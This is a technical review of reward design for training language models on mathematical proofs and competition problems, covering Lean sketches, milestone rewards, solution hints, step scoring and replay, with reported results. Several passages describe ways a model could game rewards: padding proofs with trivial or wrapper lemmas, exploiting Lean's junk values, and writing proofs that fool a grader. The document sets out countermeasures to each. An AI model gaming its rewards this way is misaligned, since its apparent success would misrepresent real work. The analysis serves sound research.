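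This certainty does not prevent all-fail groups. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model with Lean as the verifier. From a collection of 140,000 problems, they chose about 10,000 that earlier researchers had already solved, because problems the model cannot solve produce no useful update. To learn from harder theorems, a model needs credit for parts of a proof.

### Proofs with gaps

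Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry` in place of the missing part. The following sketch uses two gaps to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6:

```
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

The first line states the theorem for every integer n. Each `have` line states a lemma and leaves its proof as a gap. The last line calls `omega`, a procedure for linear integer arithmetic, which derives the theorem from the two lemmas. Lean checks this derivation even though the lemmas are unproved, so it certifies that the lemmas imply the theorem.

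Suppose a model then proves `h2` but not `h3`. Lean certifies that the lemma is true and that it belongs to a plan that would prove the theorem. The model can prove the lemma by any method, without following a reference solution. *Seed-Prover* (2025) states each lemma separately from the main theorem, which makes it easy to see which lemmas still need a proof and to combine lemmas from different attempts.

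The derivation itself must have no gaps, or the lemmas might have nothing to do with the theorem. The instructions in *DreamProver* (2026) therefore allow `sorry` in the lemmas but not in the proof of the main goal. The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also puts the finished lemmas back into the original proof and runs Lean on the complete proof.

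### Lemmas as training problems

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) turned the gaps into new training problems. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, planned a proof in words and wrote a Lean sketch with gaps. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to fill them. Each gap became two theorems, one to prove from scratch and one to prove assuming the earlier lemmas. In the example above, the model would prove `h3` once without `h2` and once with `h2` as an assumption.

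The prover could therefore learn from a lemma even if it never proved the theorem that the lemma came from. Each lemma was a separate problem, so credit for proving it did not affect the comparison between attempts at the full theorem. This avoids the danger that training favours a safe partial proof over a risky attempt at a full one.

For some theorems, the prover failed to write a complete proof directly but filled every gap in the sketch. Ren and colleagues joined these pieces into full proofs and combined them with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, producing several hundred examples for the main model to imitate. They then trained this model with GRPO on theorems it could already solve, sampling 32 attempts per theorem. They relied mainly on an outcome reward, so failed attempts earned nothing for the lemmas they had proved.

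During this training, the final proofs often departed from the lemmas in the plan. Ren and colleagues therefore added a *consistency reward* early in training, which penalised proofs that left out any planned lemma. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. But if the plan contained `h2` and `h3`, the reward would also penalise the valid proof that checks all six remainders.

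With 32 attempts per problem, the largest model solved 82.4% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean. It also solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. These scores come from the whole training method, so they do not show how much the lemmas or the consistency reward contributed.

### Rewards for each tactic

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave credit for smaller steps. When Lean rejects a proof, it also reports which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun used these reports to assign a reward to each tactic:

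| Tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| In a proof that Lean accepts | 1 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.1 |

Every token in an attempt receives the usual GRPO advantage for the outcome. The first token of each tactic also receives the tactic's reward minus the share of the group's attempts that succeeded. Kim and Yun chose the first token because it normally names the tactic, and the choice of tactic determines much of what follows.

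Suppose one attempt in a group of four succeeds. The first token of each tactic in the successful proof has an advantage of 1.73 + 0.75 = 2.48. In the failed proofs, it is about −0.88 before the first error and −0.93 from there on. If all four attempts fail, the outcome term is zero, which leaves −0.05 before the first error and −0.1 from there on. The all-fail group now produces an update, but every advantage is negative, so the update discourages valid tactics too, though only half as strongly as errors. A marking scheme would give the better failed attempts a positive advantage.

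Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 theorems. The table gives the percentage of problems that one of them, STP-Lean, solved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts. ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics. The last three rows each change one part of the method.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
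| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Same penalty (−0.1) before and after an error | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Later tactics not counted as errors | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Tactic credit on every token | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

With 64 attempts, tactic rewards improved STP-Lean's score by 1.3 points on miniF2F, or about three of its 244 test problems, but did not improve its score on ProofNet. With the same number of attempts, they improved the score of a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 by 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 points on ProofNet. Tactic rewards worked less well without the outcome reward, with STP-Lean reaching 56.8% on miniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet.

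In the row with equal penalties, the rewards no longer depend on where the first error occurred. They only add weight to the first token of each tactic according to whether the whole proof succeeded. Yet the miniF2F scores barely changed, so most of the gain there may come from focusing the outcome reward on the choice of tactic. Knowing which steps were valid seems to have added about one point on ProofNet, but the standard deviations for these scores are as high as 0.8 points.

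Kim and Yun compare their rewards to potential-based shaping but don't claim that the rewards leave the best strategy unchanged. Ng and colleagues' theorem would not guarantee this, because it requires a reward that depends only on the states before and after a step. Under Kim and Yun's scheme, the same opening tactic receives 1 if the rest of the proof succeeds and −0.05 if a later tactic fails.

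### The work that remains

A partial proof can also be valued by what is left to prove. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues, 2024) does this for Coq, another proof assistant. It estimates a value for each open goal, called an *obligation*, and multiplies the values together.

To see why multiplication makes sense, suppose an obligation that needs k more steps has the value 0.9ᵏ. Multiplying the values then adds up the steps:

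| Open obligations | Value | Obligations to close |
|---|---|---|
| One that needs 6 steps | 0.53 | 1 |
| Three that need 2 steps each | 0.53 | 3 |
| Three that need 3 steps each | 0.39 | 3 |

Splitting the first obligation into three does not raise the value unless it reduces the total work. Giving one point per closed obligation would instead triple the reward for the same six steps, so a model could score higher simply by cutting its proof into smaller pieces.

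The method depends on good estimates. In one illustration, the system must prove that n + 0 = n. It estimates that four steps remain if the proof opens with the tactic `intros`, and six if it opens with induction. It tries `intros` first, but every estimate for the next step is above six, so it returns to induction and finds a proof. A search can recover from a poor estimate, but a training reward based on the first estimate would have favoured the wrong opening.

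Sanchez-Stern and colleagues used the estimates only to decide which partial proof to extend. Their system proved 21.4% of about 12,000 test theorems, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier search tool. It also proved 226 more theorems (9%) than a version of the earlier tool that had their other improvements but kept its original search.

### True lemmas that do not help

Lean can certify that a lemma is true, but not that it is useful. Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 IMO, where the problem is to find every function f from the integers to the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. Their model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation and then called `omega`, which failed because it cannot reason about an unknown function. The substitutions received the smaller penalty because they were all valid, even though they made no meaningful progress.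 The usual solution sets a = 0 and keeps b general.

Other lemmas belong to a full solution but contain almost none of the work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, show a sketch by their system for a 1999 Putnam problem. Contestants must prove that a polynomial p that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The sketch has five lemmas:

| Lemma | Work needed |
|---|---|
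| The claim holds if p = 0 | Almost none |
| Otherwise p = h²q, where q is always positive | Substantial |
| Every such q is a sum of two squares, f₁² + f₂² | Substantial |
| Then p = (hf₁)² + (hf₂)² | One line of algebra |
| A sum of two squares has the form the theorem requires | Almost none |

If a reward counted proved lemmas equally, an attempt could earn three fifths of the credit without doing either of the substantial steps.

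None of these systems rewards a model for the share of lemmas it has proved in an unfinished olympiad proof, which would be the closest formal equivalent of a marking scheme. *Seed-Prover 1.5* and *Goedel-Code-Prover* reward the plan before its lemmas are proved, and both include measures against useless lemmas.

#### Using a model to judge the plan

*Seed-Prover 1.5*, from ByteDance, includes a model that turns a proof in ordinary language into a Lean sketch. During training, a sketch receives a reward of +1 if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model gives it a quality score of at least 0.7. Otherwise it receives −1.

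A language model also tries to prove or refute each lemma, and the sketch fails if even one is false. The instructions for the quality score rule out trivial lemmas and those that only repeat an assumption or the whole theorem. They also rule out a "wrapper" lemma, which restates the theorem under a new name and takes the other lemmas as inputs. Lean would accept such a sketch, even though the wrapper's gap would leave out the whole argument connecting the lemmas.

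Lemmas as hard as the original theorem receive a low score. To discourage padding, the total is multiplied by the share of valid lemmas that the main proof uses. A sketch that would score 8 out of 10 falls to 6.4 if its main proof uses only four of its five valid lemmas.

These measures reintroduce the problem of unreliable graders. Lean checks the structure, but a language model has to judge whether the lemmas are true and make the theorem easier. The results do not show how well these judgments work as a reward. The full system solved 580 of 660 Putnam problems, compared with 359 for its Lean prover alone, but it also used a separate model for ordinary-language proofs, repeated decomposition and more computation. The Lean prover was trained with an outcome reward.

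Judging usefulness is also difficult in a search. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a language model rates each proposed step out of 100, but only 25 points are for reducing the work left in the main theorem. The rest are for fitting the earlier steps, being specific and avoiding repetition. A separate guideline caps irrelevant steps at 20 points, so the model has to recognise that a step is irrelevant even if it meets the other criteria.

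#### Measuring the plan with a formula

Li and colleagues avoid a language-model judge. Their system proves that computer programs meet their specifications, so its results may not carry over to olympiad problems. The score for splitting a goal G into lemmas is

S = v × max(1 − D / d(G), 0)

Here v is 1 if Lean derives the goal from the lemmas and random tests find no counterexample to any of them, and 0 otherwise. The proof must use every lemma. The difficulty d(G) is the number of logical and program operators in the goal. D combines the difficulties of the lemmas:

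D = T log(exp(d(L_1)/T) + … + exp(d(L_k)/T))

When T is small, D is close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma. In one example, the goal has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54. A lemma that restates the goal would score zero.

The random tests are necessary because a false lemma can make even a difficult goal easy to derive, since anything follows from a contradiction. The tests found a false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Some false lemmas may still pass because the tests try only a limited number of cases.

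The formula is more lenient about splitting than *QEDCartographer* is. Sixteen lemmas with 8 operators each have 128 operators in total, but they give D ≈ 10.8 and a score of 0.40. The score can therefore rise when the hardest lemma becomes simpler, even if the total work grows. This is reasonable if the hardest lemma is the main obstacle, but it makes the score a poor measure of the remaining work.

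Counting operators is also a crude measure of difficulty, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The statement that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes has very few operators, but nobody has proved it. On one benchmark, an earlier form of the score gave a better value to a solved problem than to an unsolved one about 90% of the time. This may be partly because problems with short statements tend to be easier. This result does not show that the score can be used to choose the best of several plans for the same theorem.

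Reinforcement learning with this score raised the success rate on that benchmark from 26.9% to 29.1% with one run of the system per problem, and from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32 runs. Li and colleagues trained only once, so they cannot say whether these gains are statistically significant. They report that simply combining the score with a reward for finished proofs made planning dominate the updates, and the model stopped improving at proving lemmas, so they used the score only for planning and taught the model to prove lemmas by imitation.

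### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks a proof of the statement it receives, which may differ from the intended problem. Many differences arise because Lean assigns default values, which the ByteDance researchers call "junk values", to operations that are undefined in ordinary mathematics. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

A default value can make a statement trivial. Suppose contestants must prove that a is at least b, and someone writes this in Lean as a − b ≥ 0 for natural numbers. Lean sets a − b to 0 when b is larger than a, so the statement is true for every a and b, and a model can prove it without solving the problem. The same default can also make a reasonable lemma false, such as (a − b) + b = a, which fails whenever b is larger than a.

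Such mistakes affect real results. When the ByteDance researchers tested their system on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it sometimes proved a trivial or simplified version because the formal statement was wrong. They left these cases out of their list of solved problems. Using random tests, Li and colleagues found counterexamples to 47 of the 427 goals in their benchmarks. If such a goal appeared in training, every attempt to prove it would fail, so it would look like a very hard problem, and milestone rewards would train the model to work towards a proof that does not exist.

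Random tests can catch some false statements, but not true statements that are too easy. The ByteDance researchers therefore give the model that checks lemmas a list of common default values and tell it to look for missing conditions, such as a requirement that a denominator not be zero. The model can also compare a statement with a description in ordinary language, which Lean cannot do because the description is not part of the formal proof. Even established benchmarks need such checks. Ren and colleagues started from a revised version of miniF2F and corrected three more statements.

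## Do milestone rewards produce full solutions, and do they beat the alternatives?

A milestone reward is useful only if the trained model produces more full solutions. Fu and colleagues tested this for PPM, which rewards each segment of an attempt for the new milestones it reaches. Their tasks all have answers that a program can check and don't require proofs, so success in their experiments means a correct final answer.

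### Synthetic tasks

In Multi-Countdown, the model solves n separate number puzzles and gets the outcome reward only if all of them are right. One puzzle is to make 82 from the numbers 20, 32, 59 and 75, for example as 59 − 20 − 32 + 75. In Matrix Manipulation, the model applies n operations, such as rotations or reflections, in turn to a grid of numbers, so one mistake makes every later result wrong. PPM beat the outcome reward on both tasks, and its lead grew with n. The lead grew faster in Multi-Countdown, where no step depends on another, as Theorem 5.1 predicts. Both tasks suit milestones unusually well because the steps are known in advance and easy to check.

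The results on GSM-Infinite are less clear-cut. It generates word problems in which the model must work out a series of linked quantities, such as the number of schools in a town, while ignoring irrelevant facts. The number of operations needed is n. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 400 million tokens with each reward. They took the milestones from the generator's own solutions, so errors in extracting milestones could not affect the result. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

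| Training | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| VeriFree | 82.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| Reward for correct steps | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| PPM, one score per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| PPM, credit for each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

VeriFree also uses the reference solution, but without a judge. It rewards reasoning that makes the solution's text more probable. In the next row, a judge rewards each segment for being logically sound, whether or not it makes progress.

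On the easiest problems, the outcome reward slightly beats segment-level PPM. Milestones add little there because the untrained model already solves 13.4% of these problems. If they were all equally hard, about 90% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. At n = 16, segment-level PPM succeeds about five times as often as the outcome reward. At n = 24, it succeeds twice as often, while a single milestone score for the whole attempt does no better than the outcome reward.

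The untrained model does equally well at n = 16 and n = 24, though the longer problems should be harder if every success required all the steps. Some of its successes may be lucky guesses, since the answers are often small whole numbers, and an outcome reward would reinforce those guesses too.

Fu and colleagues also changed one part of PPM at a time at n = 24:

| Version of PPM | Success rate (%) |
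|---|---|
| Complete method | 19.1 |
| Also learns from attempts cut off by the length limit | 17.1 |
| Segments scaled to the length of each attempt | 14.8 |
| Advantages divided by the standard deviation | 7.1 |
| No outcome reward | 6.3 |

In this experiment, PPM normally adds the outcome reward to the milestone reward. The last row shows that with milestones alone, the model succeeded 6.3% of the time, which is less than with the outcome reward alone and barely more than with no training. So on this task, the gain came from combining the two rewards. Fu and colleagues found that the outcome reward helps the model learn to format its answer and finish within the token limit.

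### Competition problems

Fu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,287 competition problems, mostly from the Polaris collection. A Gemini model wrote the reference solutions, and they kept only problems where the model's answer matched the known one. They limited attempts to 8,192 tokens in training and 16,384 in testing. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. AIME and HMMT are American contests whose problems have final answers.

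| Training | Training problems | Held-out problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 41.6 | 51.0 | 34.6 |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 21.0 | 26.4 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 20.3 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 35.4 |
| VeriFree | 23.8 | 46.1 | 56.9 | 35.8 |
| PPM | 25.8 | 45.9 | 53.5 | 37.9 |

PPM leads the outcome reward by 5.5 points on the training problems but by 1.8 on held-out ones. It trails by 2.5 points on AIME and leads by 2.5 on HMMT, but each contest has 30 problems, so both differences are less than one problem. When the model gets eight attempts at each held-out problem, the results for the two rewards are nearly equal, at 80.7% and 80.6%.

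This pattern suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to the training problems. The same effect was extreme with imitation, which raised the share of training problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts from 29.2% to 60.9% but made the model far worse on everything else. PPM avoids this collapse, probably because the model learns from its own writing and the reference solution affects training only through the judge's scores.

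VeriFree does about as well as PPM on these problems without extracting or judging milestones, so the case for milestones is weak on problems that the model sometimes solves.

### Problems the model had never solved

The case is stronger on the hardest problems. Fu and colleagues took the problems Qu and colleagues had collected for *POPE* and kept the 601 that the model failed in all 16 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. From these, they selected the 382 that it could sometimes solve after reading the first ten paragraphs of a solution. Here they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the PPM reward alone. The table gives success rates with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

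| Training | Token limit in training | One attempt (%) | At least one of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Outcome reward | 4,096 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| VeriFree | 4,096 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Reward for correct steps | 4,096 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| POPE | 4,096 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| PPM | 4,096 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| Outcome reward | 8,192 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| PPM | 8,192 | 3.9 | 12.5 |

With the outcome reward, only about 0.2% of attempts could contribute to an update, and training changed nothing, whereas about 95% could contribute with PPM. The model trained at 4,096 tokens almost never finished within that limit, succeeding in 0.5% of attempts, but it succeeded in 3.5% when the limit was four times as long. Because the reward was for milestones throughout training, this is Fu and colleagues' best evidence that a model can learn from milestones and then produce complete answers.

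The gain is modest in absolute terms. With eight attempts per problem, the model solves about 57 of the 382 problems, up from about 9, so roughly 85% remain unsolved. Fu and colleagues also appear to have tested the model on the same 382 problems they used for training. Each milestone score reveals something about the reference solution, so over many updates the model could learn parts of these solutions without getting better at hard problems in general. The small gains on held-out Polaris problems make this a real possibility, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that testing generalisation properly would take larger datasets.

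They were also surprised that, with eight attempts, the model trained at 4,096 tokens solved about nine more problems than the one trained at 8,192. With a single attempt, the longer limit did slightly better. Their explanation is that at 8,192 tokens the model can sometimes finish, so it learns to hurry and guess an answer, while at 4,096 it can't finish and goes as far as it can. They expect the hurrying to stop when the limit is long enough for a complete solution. The shorter outputs of the model trained at 8,192 tokens fit this explanation, but two training limits are too few to confirm it.

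### Giving the model part of the solution

A reference solution can also help without milestones. A model that starts partway through the solution has less left to do and succeeds more often, so it can learn from an ordinary outcome reward. The hope is that it will later solve the whole problem unaided.

POPE, as Beliaev describes it, gives the model the shortest opening of a solution that leads to some successes. In Fu and colleagues' version, half the prompts in each batch included the first paragraph of the reference solution and an instruction to continue it without restating it. POPE tripled the untrained model's success rate on single attempts, but PPM's rate was about three times POPE's.

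That comparison may be unfair to POPE. Fu and colleagues chose the 382 problems because ten paragraphs of help made them solvable, but they gave POPE only one paragraph. If that was often not enough, many problems would still have produced all-fail groups. A longer opening might have narrowed the gap. They also did not report POPE's results at the longer training limit.

#### Hints that grow when the model fails

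*GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts how much help the model gets during training. The model first attempts each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, the program adds the first quarter of the reference solution to the prompt and the model tries again. In later stages, the hint can grow to half and then three quarters of the solution. Once an attempt succeeds, the program leaves the prompt unchanged, so the model gets help only when it would otherwise learn nothing.

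Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 18,300 competition problems. Its average over six benchmarks was 44.2% with GHPO and 40.9% with ordinary GRPO. Training on easier problems first gave 41.5%, and adding a fixed hint of half the solution to the hard problems raised that to 42.2%. On one olympiad benchmark, GHPO scored slightly lower than GRPO, 38.9% to 39.6%. Even in later stages of training, about 60% of the problems in a batch still needed a hint.

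#### Holding the success rate near one half

Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, adjusts the length of the opening to keep the average success rate near 50%. GRPO learns by comparing successes with failures, and a group of eight attempts contains the most success-failure pairs when four succeed. That gives 16 pairs (4 × 4), compared with 7 (1 × 7) when only one succeeds.

Every ten updates, a program compares the recent success rate with this target and estimates the right opening length from its last two settings. Suppose the model succeeded 70% of the time when given 40% of the solution, and 60% of the time when given 30%. Extending the line through these two points to the target suggests giving it 20%. The program changes the length by at most 5 percentage points at a time, so it moves to 25%. Problems that were harder at the start get slightly longer openings than easy ones. Over the last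 fifth of training, the program shortens every opening to zero, so the model finishes by practising whole problems.

The model's answer starts with the opening of the reference solution, but the update ignores those tokens, so the model is trained only to continue from the opening, not to copy it.

Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems with final answers and gave every method the same amount of computation. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems of the same difficulty and on MATH-500, an easier benchmark.

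| Training | Held-out hard problems (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 57.8 |
| GRPO | 30.1 | 63.7 |
| GRPO without the unsolved problems | 30.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 33.1 | 64.7 |
| Fixed openings for each problem | 36.2 | 65.4 |
| One opening length, gradually reduced | 36.8 | 67.4 |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2 | 70.1 |

These gains are on new problems, so they are better evidence of general improvement than PPM's gains on the 382 hard problems. Without help at test time, the trained model also solved about 17% of the training problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. The method's advantage over GRPO shrank as models grew, from 22.2 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 9.2 at 4 billion, so it may be small for large models.

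The result calls for some caution because Beliaev is a single independent researcher and has not released the training code. The equal budget also excludes the computation used to measure each problem's difficulty beforehand. Because continuing a solution takes fewer tokens than writing a whole one, AdaPrefix-GRPO went through the problems about 2.1 times while GRPO went through them once. To check whether this explained the result, Beliaev ran GRPO for the same number of updates, which took more computation, and it remained far behind.

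#### Which steps the model practises

Milestone rewards and solution openings train the model on different parts of a proof. The theory of PPM showed that a milestone reward gives most of its signal on the early steps, since few attempts reach the late ones. A model that starts partway through a solution practises the late steps first. If a proof depends on an idea near the beginning, a long opening reveals it, and the model has to find it only once the opening is short enough to leave it out. In the polynomial problem, for example, an opening that included the pigeonhole step would give the model the idea of comparing the n polynomials but leave it to prove the lemma. If the hard part is at the end, an opening helps with it directly, while a milestone reward gives no signal there until the model reaches it.

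One clear advantage of openings for proofs is that the grader only has to recognise complete ones, not judge how far an unfinished attempt has got.

### Scoring steps only when every attempt fails

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, needs no reference solution during training. It uses a *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of a solution, but applies the step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. If some attempts succeed and others fail, VeriGate is identical to GRPO.

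In that case, each step gets its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same attempt. The advantage is the difference between this total and the group's average total, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose one failed attempt has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9 and 0.2.

| Attempt | Step | Score | Total from this step on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | +1.57 |
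| First | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.13 |
| First | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.15 |
| Second | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.45 |
| Second | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.99 |

The two opening steps have the same score, but the update favours the one that led to a better second step. The final steps have low totals partly because no later steps add to them. The totals also favour attempts with more steps. If one attempt had four steps, another had two, and every step scored 0.5, the update would encourage the longer attempt's opening step and slightly discourage the shorter one's.

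Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on problems with final answers. They report that relative gains over GRPO, averaged across six benchmarks, were about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, and the larger model's from 42.0% to 43.6%. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, where its accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

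The VeriGate experiments support restricting when step scores count. The smaller model averaged only 10.0% accuracy when it trained on the product of its step scores for every problem. Using that product only for all-fail groups raised the average to 26.7%, not far below VeriGate's.

It is less clear whether VeriGate helps a model solve problems it could not already solve. Agrawal and colleagues trained separately on problems that still earned no reward after an epoch of GRPO. The average outcome reward stayed close to zero for all the methods they plotted, ending at 0.016 with VeriGate and 0.017 with the product of step scores. The model was updated using its failed attempts but still produced hardly any correct answers. They say that VeriGate reduced the share of problems on which every attempt failed faster than the other methods did, but the graph they cite shows a different quantity.

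A likely reason is that a step can be correct without bringing the proof closer to completion. Fu and colleagues' reward for correct steps had the same weakness, reaching 0.9% on their hardest problems compared with 3.5% for PPM. Their reward scored steps on every problem, so it did not test VeriGate, but the result suggests that a reference solution adds something that checking correctness does not.

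### Getting more from rare successes

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, another option is to make better use of that one success while still rewarding only full solutions.

#### Replaying proofs

One system that does this, the 30-billion-parameter model SU-01, was trained on actual proofs (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*). In the last stage of SU-01's training, DeepSeekMath-V2 scores each attempt at a mathematics problem 1 if the whole argument is valid, rigorous and complete, and 0 otherwise, even if the attempt proves every lemma but one.

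When the model proves a problem that it usually fails, the training program can store the proof and reuse it in later updates. The stored proof can then provide a signal even when every new attempt fails. Ordinary GRPO would use the proof once and throw it away. Because an older version of the model wrote the stored proof, the update compares the proof's probability under the current model with its probability under the older one.

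SU-01's training also uses failed attempts without assigning them points. When a group's average reward is below 0.5, the program turns each of its failed attempts into a new prompt, which contains the original problem, the failed proof, and instructions to find the faults and write a complete proof. These prompts make up about a fifth of later batches. A useful lemma in a failed attempt can therefore help the model reach a full solution without a grader having to recognise the lemma or decide what it is worth. The program does not turn failed repairs into further prompts.

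SU-01 scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench when it wrote each proof directly, and 70.2% when it could repeatedly check and revise its work. With the same checking and revision, it scored 35 of 42 points on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A model can therefore become strong at proofs without a milestone reward. It is unclear how much replay contributed, because SU-01 had also imitated 338,000 examples written by a stronger model and trained on problems with final answers.

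If the grader accepts a flawed proof, replay may reinforce the same flaw many times. Before grading, Li and colleagues replace malformed or highly repetitive outputs with a fallback answer, which guards against formatting tricks but not against a convincing false argument. Replay also can't help with a problem the model has never solved, because it needs a first success.

#### Rewarding unlikely proofs

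*Rewarding the Unlikely*, by He, Fried and Welleck, addresses a different way that training can lose rare successes. They found that when a group contains several correct proofs, GRPO mostly reinforces those the model was already likely to write. The model becomes more reliable on problems it can solve, but finds few new kinds of proof. They therefore give a correct proof less reward the more probable it was under the model.

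For instance, if two correct proofs earned 1.0 and 0.8 and two failures earned 0, the mean would be 0.45 and the advantages +0.55, +0.35, −0.45 and −0.45, so the unusual proof, which earned 1.0, would be reinforced most strongly. He and colleagues report that this raised the chance of at least one success when the model made many attempts. Since Lean checked every proof, they did not have to worry that an unusual proof had been wrongly accepted. If a language model were the grader, some of the most surprising proofs it accepted would probably be wrong. The method changes nothing when every attempt in a group fails.

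In two of the experiments above, dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which also favours rare successes, lowered AdaPrefix-GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems from 48.2% to 44.1% and PPM's success rate at n = 24 from 19.1% to 7.1%.

#### Dropping unsolved problems

Leaving the problem out is the response to an all-fail group that requires the least computation. By itself, it improves results only slightly. In Beliaev's table, it scores 30.8% on held-out problems, compared with 30.1% for GRPO on the full set. Researchers often combine it with other methods. Li and colleagues, for example, removed problems too hard for SU-01 before reinforcement learning began.

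### Comparing the methods

The methods differ in what they need before they can produce any signal.

| Method | Reference solution | What the grader must judge | Earlier success on the problem | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone rewards | Usually | Unfinished attempts | Not needed | More milestones but no more full solutions |
| Hints and openings | Needed | Complete attempts | Needed only with help | The model is given the key idea |
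| Step scores for all-fail groups | Not needed | Individual steps | Not needed | Correct steps that lead nowhere |
| Replay | Not needed | Complete attempts | At least one | Repeating a wrongly accepted proof |
| Extra weight for unlikely successes | Not needed | Complete attempts | At least one | Reinforcing a proof that fooled the grader |
| Dropping unsolved problems | Not needed | Complete attempts | At least one | The hardest problems are never learned |

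The last three methods do not help with a problem the model has never solved. If nobody has solved it, there is also no reference solution, so hints cannot be used and milestone rewards lose their usual source of milestones. Step scores remain possible, but they have the weakest record on such problems.

When a reference solution exists, the choice is mainly between rewarding milestones and giving the model the opening of the solution. The only direct comparison in these experiments is between PPM and POPE. PPM did better on problems with final answers, but the version of POPE it was tested against gave little help. Fu and colleagues did not test a method that adjusts the opening during training, and Beliaev did not test milestone rewards. In Beliaev's experiment, adjusting the opening raised accuracy by 12 points over fixed openings, so PPM's win over POPE does not show that it would beat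 AdaPrefix-GRPO.

Results from separate papers cannot fill this gap because the models, problems, token limits and starting success rates differed. PPM raised the untrained model's success rate on its hardest problems about ninefold, but it started from 0.4%, so the gain was only about three percentage points. AdaPrefix-GRPO roughly doubled the untrained model's success rate on held-out problems, starting from 22.8%.

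The same caution applies to proofs. SU-01, trained with a reward of 1 or 0, scored 57.6% on IMO-ProofBench, and QED-Nano, trained with marking schemes, scored 40.0%. The simpler reward may not be the reason for SU-01's higher score, because SU-01 is more than seven times as large and the two models had different starting points, training problems and graders.

A fair test would train copies of one model on the same proof problems with the same amount of computation, changing only the reward. QED-Nano included no comparison run with an outcome reward. Kim and Yun compared rewards in Lean, but none of their rewards gave positive credit for a lemma in a failed proof, so they did not test milestone rewards.

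Proof benchmarks also give partial credit, so the comparison should count full solutions. It should use problems outside the training set, including problems the original model never solved. A third copy of the model, trained on problems that come with the start of a solution, would show whether milestones are worth the extra difficulty of grading unfinished work.

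## When does partial credit hold a model back?

A reward can rank a full solution above every partial one and still slow training down. The prerequisite rule that Fu and colleagues add to PPM can keep the full solution as the best strategy, but it does not determine how long the model takes to learn it. If partial solutions are much more common than full ones, the model may first learn to write partial solutions almost every time, and full solutions can become even rarer. This can happen even when every partial solution is genuine and correct as far as it goes.

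### Why common attempts gain the most

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this effect mathematically. They give each possible output y a number z(y), its *logit*, which determines its probability:

π(y) = exp(z(y)) / (the sum of exp(z) over all outputs)

In the simplest case, where changing one output's logit does not affect the others, training changes each logit at the rate

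dz(y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

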